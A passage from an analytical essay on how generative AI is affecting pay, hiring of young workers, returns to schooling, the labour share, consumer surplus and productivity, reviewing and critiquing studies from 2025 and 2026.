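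Even if the pay penalty for using AI disappears, pay may not recover. Once clients assume that everyone uses AI, they have no reason to pay some workers less for using it, but they may offer everyone the lower price. Someone who still works without AI would then have to prove it. Freelancers who wrote their own cover letters faced a similar problem when those letters lost value after other people began to generate theirs.

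For now, many workers hide their AI use. The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* describes an employee whose managers came to assume that AI had done all his good work. He thinks this delayed a promotion. Hiding AI use can also feel dishonest. One person quoted in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) would mention that AI had done almost everything, "otherwise I'd be taking way more credit than I deserve".

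### Do buyers pay more for human-made work?

Some goods are worth more to buyers because a person made them. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many label experiments, in which researchers show everyone the same work and change only what they say about its origin. People told that AI had made a painting liked it less and rated it less beautiful, less profound and worth less. AI labels also lowered ratings of music and the credibility of news headlines. In one experiment cited in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), readers preferred news articles labelled as human-written, although the computer-written articles had scored higher on credibility without labels.

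In a survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of people said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-generated work, but they did not have to pay anything. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people part of a short story and asked how much money or work they would give to read the rest. People rated the story lower when it was labelled as AI-written, but they offered just as much to finish it and spent as long reading. This was true even of the 36 per cent who said they valued human writing more.

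In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested the preference in a small market for computer games. People designed games by telling an AI coding agent, over three rounds of changes, how to improve a very plain one. A language model also designed games on its own, sending the same coding agent a single message without testing the result. Other participants then said how much of their own money they would pay to play one of these games for at least a minute instead of the plain one.

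In the first study, buyers offered an average of 37 cents for games designed by people and 47 cents for those designed by AI. In a later study, the AI's games also beat those of 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, but by a smaller margin. Buyers rated the AI's games as more creative and more polished.

Telling buyers whether a human or an AI had designed a game hardly changed what they paid. Across the studies, the AI's games earned 6.8 cents more than the human ones when buyers did not know the designer, and 6.0 cents more when they did. The difference between these two figures has a margin of error of roughly 6 cents either way, so the studies could have missed a modest preference for human designers. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer also made no difference.

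The designers had not expected this result. Before seeing the AI's idea, amateurs predicted that its game would sell for 9 cents less than their own, and professionals predicted 17 cents less. After watching the AI work, people made somewhat better games but took slightly less pride in them.

An art auction experiment by Mandel and Imas produced the opposite result, with people bidding less for art they believed involved AI. Even a little AI involvement lowered bids a lot, as if it had contaminated the whole work (cited in McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026, *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*).

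This may help explain the result for the games, because every human designer in that market worked with an AI coding agent. Buyers were therefore choosing between games made partly by AI and games made entirely by AI. If a small amount of AI removes most of the premium, the label could have little further effect. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people who work with AI than about goods made entirely by hand. The products also differ. A buyer may want a painting partly for its connection with the painter, but few people care who designed a game they will play for a minute.

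Art buyers pay for AI work by well-known artists. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025) reports that an auction of AI art at Christie's raised $728,784. More than a third came from one work by Refik Anadol, whose art has appeared at events such as the World Economic Forum in Davos.

According to *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty* (2026), people gave the user more credit for an image if the AI had been personalised, but did not value the image more.

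### Proving that a person made it

A seller can charge extra for human work only if buyers believe a human did it. Readers on Amazon can suspect any new book of being AI-generated, and an honest author has no easy way to show otherwise. McGurk and Khachaturov expect human work to become a mark of status as AI output gets cheaper, and they propose a system for verifying that a human did the work.

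A buyer may want one of three things from a person. A patient may want a therapist's attention, a collector may want a pot that a particular potter made, and a client may want a lawyer who is answerable for the advice. Each needs a different kind of proof. A professional licence already provides much of that proof for lawyers and for translators whose signature a court requires.

Much of this work will involve some AI, so McGurk and Khachaturov count work as human if the customer is paying partly for the person's judgement, attention or responsibility, even if the person used AI. By this test, a therapist who has AI type up the notes still provides human work, while a potter who signs factory-made pots does not.

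McGurk and Khachaturov call the system "labor infrastructure" because they want it to protect workers' bargaining power as well as reassure customers. Workers should be able to take their records from one platform to another, and outsiders should be able to audit the system without seeing private information. These aims may conflict, because convincing proof that somebody wrote a novel unaided might require a recording of them writing it. McGurk and Khachaturov list surveillance among the risks.

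Verification also creates no premium where buyers don't care who did the work. In the game market, the researchers vouched for every label, and buyers still didn't pay more. McGurk and Khachaturov concede that the premium may be high for each worker but provide a living for few people, and that industrialisation generally lowered the earnings of hand workers instead of making their work a luxury. The proposal seems most useful for art, care and professional advice, and much less useful for the product descriptions and short articles that many freelancers used to write.

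### Could a taste for human work keep the labour share high?

Standard economic models imply that if machines could do every job, nearly all income would go to the machines' owners and almost none to workers. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) examines a possible exception, work that people value partly because a human does it. For example, part of what people want from a concert is human performers, so even a perfect robot band would be a different product.

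The essay begins with a simple formula for a person's satisfaction:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here K is the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L is the quantity of human work. The taste for human work is mild, since human work can add at most 1 unit of satisfaction, while machine-made goods can provide up to 10.

As with Menger's buckets of water, the price of each depends on the value of the last unit. That value is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human work. If L stays at 1 because the number of people is limited, while machines multiply, the formula gives these results:

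| Machine-made goods per person | Value of one more unit | Value of one more unit of human work | Share of spending that goes to human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.35 | 0.37 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.37 | 99% |

When people already have plenty of machine-made goods, doubling the quantity cuts the value of one more unit by far more than half, so total spending on these goods falls. Human work is also a luxury in this model. At the prices in the third row, a person with less than about 38 per cent of the average budget buys none of it, and a very rich person spends about five-sixths of their budget on it.

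The essay then argues that this probably won't happen. One objection is that land, minerals and historical artefacts will stay scarce as well as human work, and people may never have enough of some machine-made goods, such as extra years of life. Armies and companies may also keep buying more machines to stay ahead of their rivals. Mining now makes up 1.2 per cent of the American economy, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6 per cent.

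Human work also takes time to enjoy. People who spend an evening at a concert can't spend it on anything else, so if machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, they may skip the concert even when it is free. The formula leaves this out because the value it assigns to human work doesn't depend on what else is available.

New products are probably the biggest problem for the argument. The formula assumes that machines make more of the same goods, but companies also invent new ones. Forethought compares human work with Coca-Cola. The original Coke's share of American soda sales fell from over 50 per cent in 1940 to under 20 per cent as companies developed hundreds of other drinks. If the only other drink had been 7Up, people would have tired of it and spent more on Coke. Hubmer (2023), which the essay cites, finds that richer Americans spend more of their budgets on goods that take a lot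 of labour to produce, yet the labour share has fallen as the country has grown richer, because new technology kept creating new uses for machines.

The game market gives this objection some support, since buyers readily accepted machine-made products in place of human-made ones. It is not a direct test, because buyers had far fewer machine-made goods than they could want. Sport and chess are better examples for the other side. Computers have long played chess better than people, but people still spend more to watch humans play than to watch computers.

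Forethought concludes that people's preference for human work will probably slow the fall in the labour share without reversing it. Wages could still rise, because a small share of a much larger total income can be more than workers earn now. But even a labour share well above zero might not help most workers if nearly all of it went to a few star performers.

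## Pay and jobs in national statistics since 2022

Freelancers and experiment volunteers are a small part of the workforce, so studies of them cannot show whether skill has lost value across a whole economy. National surveys, tax records and payroll data cover far more people but rarely show who uses AI. Most economists therefore compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

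In the United States, these comparisons show a fairly clear drop in the hiring of young people for jobs exposed to AI. They also show a smaller, less certain fall in the extra pay that comes with more schooling, though nobody has yet shown that AI caused either change.

### What a year of schooling pays

Economists usually estimate the value of schooling and experience with an equation that Jacob Mincer set out in 1974:

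log(hourly pay) = a + r × schooling + b × experience + c × experience²

Schooling and experience are measured in years. The return to schooling, r, is how much more people earn for each extra year of schooling, given the same experience. The squared term allows for pay that rises quickly early in a career and levels off later. Results are in log points, each equal to about 1 per cent for small changes. Surveys rarely record how long people have worked, so economists estimate experience as age minus years of schooling minus six.

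People who stay at school longer may also be more able, so r may include the effect of ability as well as what school adds. This matters less for changes in r over a few years, as long as the mix of workers stays similar.

*Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) applies difference-in-differences to r instead of pay. It uses 655,919 records from the Current Population Survey, a large American household survey, from 2018 to June 2026. It compares the most exposed quarter of occupations, which includes lawyers, financial managers and software developers, with the least exposed quarter, which includes waiters and truck drivers.

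| Return to a year of schooling, in log points | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed occupations | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| Least exposed occupations | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The main estimate is a fall of 0.55 log points, about 7 per cent of the earlier return. If two financial managers had the same experience but one had four more years of schooling, that manager would have earned about 35 per cent more before ChatGPT and about 32 per cent more afterwards.

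The pay gain from another year of experience has risen for newer workers and fallen for the most experienced. For somebody with three years' experience, another year now adds 0.26 log points more to pay than it used to. At 15 years there is no clear change, and at 25 years another year adds 0.12 log points less than it used to. The estimated change switches from positive to negative at about 18 years.

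A higher return to early experience means that people with a few years' practice have widened their pay lead over beginners. The fitted curve implies that workers with 18 years' experience gained nearly 3 per cent in pay relative to beginners and about 2.5 per cent relative to workers with 35 years' experience. More flexible curves have the same general shape but don't show precisely at what level of experience the gain peaks.

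Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest that AI has made textbook knowledge easy to obtain, which lowers the value of schooling, while judgement learned on the job is still scarce. Older workers may lose out because some of their know-how applies to ways of working that AI has replaced. The data are consistent with this explanation but cannot show how much each part contributes. Overall, a graduate with 15 years' experience in an exposed occupation earned about 3 per cent less than the comparison with unexposed occupations would predict.

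### How firm is the fall?

Pay estimates depend heavily on how researchers treat the highest earners. The survey replaces exact pay above a limit with another figure, which the Census Bureau changed in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. The change affects 11.5 per cent of records in the exposed occupations and 0.7 per cent in the others.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues treat the pay in each of these records as a minimum. Taking the new figures at face value shrinks the fall in the return to schooling from 0.55 log points to 0.09. They reasonably object that this gives every top earner in a month the same pay, whatever their education. Applying the old limit to every year gives a fall of 0.53. Still, the result calls for some caution because it depends so much on people whose exact pay is unknown. Absawy (2026) used the same survey with different methods and found that the education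 premium rose.

Another check compared two groups of occupations that both had little exposure to AI. The return to schooling fell by a similar amount, but the gap had already been narrowing before ChatGPT, while the main comparison shows no such earlier trend. The experience result holds under the different treatments of top earners, but the early-career gain is much weaker with another common measure of AI exposure.

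The mix of workers may also have changed. If employers now hire fewer beginners and choose only the best, pay figures for the first years of a career could overstate what a typical young person earns.

### Average pay in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed Danish workers about their use of AI chatbots and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues, many workers had adopted chatbots and their tasks had changed, but their average earnings and hours had not. The results ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent.

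The return to schooling could fall in Denmark without changing average pay if some workers gained what others lost. But the 3 per cent loss for mid-career American graduates is harder to reconcile with the Danish result.

One possible reason is that the Danish study compares people who use AI with people who don't. If AI makes a skill less scarce, its price also falls for people who never use AI, as it did for the illustrator who refused the tool, and the comparison would miss that fall. The study also covers an early period, when the models were much weaker than they are now.

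### Crowding in Beijing

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, found a much larger effect. They used almost 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 and had five language models assess how exposed each occupation was to AI. They compared neighbourhoods by their exposure in 2018. After ChatGPT's release, advertised pay fell by about 14 per cent for each standard deviation of extra exposure.

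He and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that AI made tasks such as coding and data analysis easier, so employers had less reason to pay a premium for them. The second is that educated workers kept crowding into the same central districts, where they competed for fewer valuable tasks. The share of high-skill jobs in these districts rose after 2021, while the pay offered for them fell.

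The pay figures credibly describe job advertisements, but they are weak evidence about AI. Average pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods peaked in 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Beijing was also going through a crackdown on technology companies, the end of the pandemic and a property slump. He and colleagues adjusted for all three, and the estimate did not shrink, but such shocks are hard to measure well for each neighbourhood. The estimated effect was largest in 2023, when few employers could have reorganised much work around AI, and the smaller estimate for 2024 could be due to chance. Advertisements also don't show directly how many workers were competing for each job.

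### An investment firm's estimate of lost pay growth

The American estimate that attracted the most attention in 2026 came from the investment firm Apollo Global Management. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, real pay grew 6.7 percentage points less in occupations highly exposed to AI than in other occupations, with no clear effect on employment. They concluded that firms were taking the gains from AI by holding down wages instead of cutting staff. Axios, in *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026), told readers they would keep their jobs but earn less.

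Edlich and Slok counted an occupation as highly exposed if people had used Anthropic's model Claude for at least half of its tasks, weighted by importance. Only 11 of the 321 occupations in their data qualified. These employ about 5.8 million people, and customer service representatives are by far the largest group.

The Chinese news site ifeng (2026), in *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包*, summarised a CNBC story in which economists responded. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, said the sample was too small to be convincing. He added that if AI makes software cheaper, firms may spend the savings elsewhere and raise other people's pay, in which case part of the gap would be a gain for other workers. Daron Acemoglu saw no convincing evidence yet that AI had significantly changed pay in any industry or group, though he thought the evidence on entry-level jobs was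 growing.

The paper's own figures give further reasons to doubt the result. Edlich and Slok call it robust, but the gap falls to 1.9 points if the threshold for high exposure is 40 per cent of tasks instead of 50. At 60 per cent, the gap is 1.7 points, which could easily be due to chance. In their appendix, real pay between 2022 and 2024 fell by an average of 0.9 per cent in the 11 occupations but rose by an average of 0.4 per cent across all 321, a gap of 1.3 points.

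One possible explanation is that the main estimate used each occupation's exposure score, although the text describes a comparison between two groups. A two-group comparison could not have produced the paper's separate estimate for blue-collar workers, because none of the 11 occupations is a blue-collar job. If the main estimate did use these scores, 6.7 points is the predicted gap between an occupation that never uses AI and one that uses it for every task. The highest actual score is 75 per cent.

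A gap of one to three points therefore looks more plausible than 6.7. It is also unclear which workers lose the most. Edlich and Slok find the largest losses in the lowest-paid occupations and no clear loss in the highest-paid, while Levy Yeyati and colleagues find the largest losses among the most educated workers.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The evidence on jobs for young people is stronger. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the American payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month.

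| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed fifths | +10% |

For every 100 jobs that workers aged 22 to 25 held in exposed occupations, 89 remained. There would have been 110 if their number had grown as fast as in other occupations, a gap of 19 per cent. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment barely reflects it because workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample.

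This gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. In a 2025 paper, Hosseini and Lichtinger also found fewer people entering junior roles. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain.

How people use AI seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to separate occupations where people mostly have Claude do tasks for them from those where they mostly work on tasks with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly have Claude do the task. It was flat or rising where they mostly work with Claude, and workers over 40 did somewhat better where working with it was more common.

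Base pay has changed little, so employers have adjusted mainly through the number of jobs. This differs from Apollo's conclusion. Pay statistics leave out people whom no company hires. The Danish averages could similarly hide a fall in hiring among the youngest workers, because it would hardly change average earnings or hours across all ages.

### Interest rates, graduates and the pandemic

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just as ChatGPT arrived, and expensive borrowing discourages companies from expanding. Many firms had also hired heavily after the pandemic and later hired less. Employers in these conditions may keep their staff but stop recruiting, which hurts young people most because they are looking for a first job.

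Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other ways. This table uses the firms they could follow back to 2018:

| What the comparison adjusts for | Employment growth at ages 22–25, most exposed fifth minus least exposed fifth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Working from home | −15.2 points |
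| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening long after rates peaked. Education explains about half. After all three adjustments, the remaining gap has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so it could be zero.

A general slump in graduate hiring could therefore explain much of the pattern. But AI could have caused such a slump, because it is good at the kind of knowledge people learn at college. If so, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which counts against an explanation based only on graduates.

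The evidence has two other weaknesses. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already moved apart during the pandemic, although by November 2022 they had roughly returned to their earlier relative positions. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, perhaps because ADP's sample has more large firms and more exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. AI probably explains part of the fall in young people's hiring, but these data cannot show how much.

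### Developers and programmers

Output, jobs and pay can diverge within a single field, such as software. AI systems solved 4.4 per cent of the problems in a standard software engineering test in 2023 and 71.7 per cent in 2024, and they have improved greatly since. These scores measure what the tools can do, but not how much software people produce with them, which employment statistics do not measure either.

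Edlich and Slok's appendix gives official figures for several software occupations. The last column multiplies the change in jobs by the change in pay, to show how much employers spend on each occupation after inflation:

| Occupation | Tasks done with Claude | Jobs, 2022–24 | Real pay, 2022–24 | Total real pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 29% | +7.8% | +1.3% | +9% |
| Software testers and quality analysts | 52% | +1.7% | −2.9% | −1% |
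| Web developers | 48% | −11.0% | +5.1% | −6% |
| Computer programmers | 75% | −17.2% | −6.1% | −22% |

In the official classification, developers design software, while programmers mostly write code, often to someone else's specification. If AI writes code, it takes over a supporting part of developers' work but the main part of programmers' work. Autor and Thompson's model would then predict better pay for developers, which is what the table shows.

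The model predicts lower pay but more jobs for programmers, as happened to inventory clerks. Instead, programmers' pay and employment both fell, which suggests that employers wanted fewer of them. Companies may have commissioned more software because code became cheaper, but the extra work seems to have gone to people with other job titles, or to AI.

These figures end in 2024, before the best coding tools appeared, and they combine beginners with experienced workers. In software development and customer service, employment has fallen among the youngest workers but held steady or grown among older ones, according to SIEPR.

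Developers' average pay, like that of the accounting clerks, can rise simply because lower-paid workers leave. Suppose a company employs four junior developers at $80,000 and six senior ones at $150,000, for an average of $122,000. If two juniors leave and nobody replaces them, the average rises almost 9 per cent, to $132,500. This effect could explain all of the 1.3 per cent rise in developers' real pay.

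Excessive hiring by technology companies after the pandemic probably explains some of the fall in junior jobs. It cannot explain the wider pattern among young workers, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find that pattern when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

### The labour share

The labour share in national accounts measures how much of the value that businesses produce goes to workers. In the American nonfarm business sector, it fell to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest figure since the series began in 1947, according to ifeng. The Employment Cost Index, a separate official measure, shows that real wages and salaries fell by 0.4 per cent in the year to June 2026.

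AI is at most a recent contributor to the long decline in the American labour share. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) cites a fall from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. That series is not directly comparable with the 52.8 per cent figure. Economists disagree about the causes of the decline, which may include automation, foreign competition, weaker unions and the growing power of large companies.

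Slower pay growth since 2022 has other explanations too. Wages rose unusually fast when workers were scarce during the pandemic, and growth has since returned to roughly its earlier rate. Well-paid industries such as technology have been cutting staff while restaurants and hospitals hire, which lowers average pay. But that shift cannot explain the slower growth in the Employment Cost Index, because the index holds the mix of jobs fixed.

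### When a smaller share means higher pay

Wages can rise even when the labour share falls. Average pay per hour equals the labour share multiplied by output per hour, so pay rises if output per hour grows enough to make up for the smaller share, much as in Autor's simple wage formula.

Autor and Kausik prove that, under certain assumptions, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on how much capital there is per hour of work. A fall in the labour share towards that level raises pay, because output grows by more than enough to make up for workers' smaller share of it. If the share falls further, pay falls too.

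They estimate that the labour share is above this level in all 12 industrialised countries they studied. In the United States, a 1 per cent fall in the share, such as from 60 to 59.4 per cent of output, would raise average pay by 2.4 per cent. They attribute 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages from 1954 to 2019 to the falling share.

The theorem is more convincing than the estimate because Autor and Kausik's formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour, which depends on the unit of measurement. If each hour of work uses $250 of capital, the logarithm is positive in dollars (250) but negative in thousands of dollars (0.25). Changing the unit could therefore reverse the conclusion.

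The result also assumes that markets are competitive and that technology causes the fall in the labour share. If the share falls because powerful companies charge more or pay less, output does not rise to compensate, and wages drop. Even when average pay rises, some workers can be worse off, and inequality can grow because people who own a lot of capital receive most of the income that moves away from labour.

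## Whether the public gains, and whether it notices

The labour share doesn't measure gains to buyers, who may get much of the benefit when skilled work becomes cheaper. By one estimate, Americans already gain more than $180 billion a year from using AI chatbots, but most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country.

### Who gets the saving

Suppose accounting firms spend $100 of staff time on a tax return, and competition keeps the price at $100 too. An AI tool then cuts the staff time to $35 and costs $5 to run, so a return costs $40. The $60 saving can go to different people:

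| Situation | Price | Buyer gains | Firm gains | Staff gain | Tool's owner gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms have the tool, and several companies sell similar ones | $40 | $60 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Only one firm has the tool | $100 | $0 | $60 | $0 | $0 |
| Only one firm has the tool, and its staff bargain for half the saving | $100 | $0 | $30 | $30 | $0 |
| All firms have the tool, but a single company sells it and adds a $50 fee | $90 | $10 | $0 | $0 | $50 |

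In the first case, a firm that charged more than $40 would lose its customers to another firm. In the second, the other firms still have to charge $100, so the firm with the tool can also charge $100 and keep the $60 it saves. In the last case, firms have no other way to cut their costs, so the tool's owner can charge them for most of the saving.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns that firms with market power may keep more of the gain from AI, and that small firms that depend on another company's AI may have to accept licence terms that reduce their profits. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites research by Babina and colleagues, who found that American firms that invested more in AI grew faster, but that the gains were concentrated among larger firms. Economists have few measurements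 of how much of the savings from AI reaches buyers as lower prices.

Weak competition can also hurt the staff. Each return now takes 35 per cent of the staff time it used to, so a firm needs nearly three times as many returns to keep everyone busy. A price cut from $100 to $40 would bring in that many if the elasticity of demand were about 1.15. If the price stays at $100, the firm gains no new customers and needs 65 per cent less staff time.

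Few workers seem to have received a share of the saving so far. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) updated their Danish study in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* and found that, by the end of 2024, even people who used chatbots daily and reported large productivity gains earned no more as a result. Pay for chatbot users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' pay, but people often change occupation because the new job pays more.

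### What people would accept to give AI up

Gross domestic product (GDP) counts most goods and services at the prices people pay. Statisticians adjust it for price changes, so if the fee for preparing a tax return falls from $100 to $40, the work still counts as one return. But if a household prepares its own return with a free chatbot, nobody sells anything and measured output falls, even though the household saves as much as $100.

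Economists can estimate this kind of gain by asking people how much money they would accept to give something up. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, for a month in return for money. Each person saw one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The analysis covers 1,491 people in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026.

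They then fitted a curve to the answers:

share who accept $p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α − β log p))

The survey answers determine α and β. The median value is the sum that half of users would accept, which is e^(−α/β). The average value is the area, up to $500, under the curve showing the share of users who would refuse each sum. For example, if 30 per cent of users would refuse $100 and 25 per cent would refuse $200, the area between those two sums adds about $27.50 to the average. Multiplying the average by the number of users and by 12 months gives the yearly consumer surplus.

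| | Users | Median value per month | Average value per month | Consumer surplus per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 98.8 million | $3.39 | $98.00 | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | 115.3 million | $11.48 | $124.50 | $172 billion |

The consumer surplus from AI was an estimated $97 billion in 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal article by Collis and Brynjolfsson quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the latest figure, $183 billion for July 2026. The growth since March came from new users, while the average value per user fell slightly.

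Consumers worldwide paid AI companies only about $14.2 billion in 2025, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that users get most of the benefit, as in the first row of the tax-return table. They also found that people valued AI about equally whichever chatbot they used, which suggests that users could easily switch if one company raised its price. But the $14.2 billion leaves out what businesses pay, and nearly half of the users surveyed used AI for work, so the comparison overstates the users' share.

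### How far to trust the estimate

Nobody in these surveys had to give anything up, and people may answer differently when the choice is real. The total also depends heavily on a minority of users. About 12 per cent refused even $500, and counting each of them at $500 accounts for roughly $60 of the $124.50 average. The half of users who value AI least account for less than $6 of that average.

The blogger stevenc81 multiplies the median by the number of users instead and gets $16 billion. This would be the right total only if every user valued AI equally, but it shows how much the official estimate depends on the highest valuations. After other corrections, stevenc81 estimates about $25 billion, with a range from $5 billion to $60 billion. But the $500 cap makes the official estimate too low if some users would demand thousands of dollars.

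A bigger problem is that each person considers giving up AI while everyone else keeps it. In the drawings example with an elasticity of 0.5, the tool cost each illustrator $500 a week, but one who then gave it up alone would lose another $250. They would want at least that much to go without the tool, and the survey method would count the $250 as a benefit. Some of the value that people place on AI at work may likewise come from avoiding the loss they would face if they gave it up while others kept it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that they don't count wider costs, such as a loss of expertise.

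### Why saved time disappears

AI saves much less of a whole working week than experiments on single tasks suggest. The first version of the Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average saving at 3 per cent of working time. Humlum told Fortune (2025) that most earlier research had focused on the occupations where people save the most time. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Those who had used AI in the previous week saved 3.8 per cent of their working time, which comes to 1.4 per cent across all workers.

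People who use AI spend some of the time it saves checking its output. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) reports a survey by SHRM, an association of personnel managers, in which AI users said they saved about six hours a week and spent about four correcting AI output. That leaves a net saving of about two hours, unless they had already subtracted the time spent on corrections.

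*No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) argues that this work will never end, because rules, customers and software keep changing and people have to keep the AI up to date. In the paper's model, it permanently takes up 5 to 7 per cent of all labour. But the model assumes that people, not other AI systems, will do the updating.

Bottlenecks also limit how much time faster work saves. Suppose a contract takes ten days, two for a law firm to draft it and eight for the client and the other side to approve it. A tool that halves the drafting time would get the contract signed in nine days, and even an instant draft would still leave the eight days of approval.

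Workers may also keep the saved time for themselves. In Korea, the time people saved had almost no correlation with how much more they produced (0.008), and Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly used it as leisure on the job. People who saved time tended to be more satisfied with their jobs even if they produced no more, which is a gain that pay and output figures don't measure. But these are workers' own estimates, and 36 per cent of users said their output had fallen since they started using AI, which seems high. In Denmark, by contrast, 85 per cent of chatbot users said they spent the saved time on other tasks.

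Companies usually have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology, which is slow. Danish workers reported the largest benefits where employers encouraged chatbot use, supplied their own chatbots and trained staff to use them, and 19 per cent there said they saved more than an hour a day. Even in those workplaces, Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in employment or the total wage bill.

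### Company profits and national productivity

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Sixty-nine per cent of the firms used AI, but about nine in ten executives said it had not changed their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

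Yotzov and colleagues measured productivity as sales per employee, which can miss gains that go to buyers through lower prices. When staff complete nearly three times as many tax returns per hour but competition cuts the price of a return to $40, the firm's sales per hour rise by only 14 per cent. This may be one reason why the 734 American finance executives surveyed by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* believed that AI had raised productivity by more than their revenue and staff numbers implied. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that the revenue will come later, or that quality has improved in ways that sales do not yet reflect.

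Profits show a similar gap. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people, many of them senior executives, by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. Of those who used AI in their work, 80 per cent said it had made them more productive. Only 37 per cent said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Review work and slack could explain this, but competition could also be forcing firms to pass the savings on to customers.

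American productivity has been growing at a healthy rate. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose by 2.4 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to revised figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Growth has averaged 2.3 per cent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle and 2.2 per cent since 1947. Quarterly growth varies widely, from an annual rate of 0.3 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 (Quartz, 2026) to 4.9 per cent in the third.

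Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. By March 2026, both Brynjolfsson and Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, saw signs of AI's effect in the national figures. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* objects that the data are noisy and that heavy spending on AI infrastructure may have driven economic growth instead. It also notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm.

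Whatever the cause, workers' pay has not kept up with productivity. Output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent over the year, while real hourly pay and benefits rose by 0.7 per cent. Nonfinancial companies' profit per unit of output rose by 18.7 per cent.

### What people expect

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and this view has spread most among young adults. In June 2026, 73 per cent of adults under 30 told the Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 61 per cent in 2024. Among people aged 65 and over, the share rose from 58 to 63 per cent.

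People are less worried about their own jobs. The table draws on *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026), the Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 Pew Research Center report, a Gallup survey reported by the news site LatestLY, and a survey of American employees by Yotzov and colleagues.

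| Survey | Who answered | Question or statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartley and colleagues, to March 2026 | American workers, about 25,100 over six rounds | Chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years | 20% on average |
| Boston Fed, December 2025 | Workers in a panel of about 1,300 household heads | Worried about losing their job due to AI (4 or 5 on a five-point scale) | 10%, up from 5% a year earlier |
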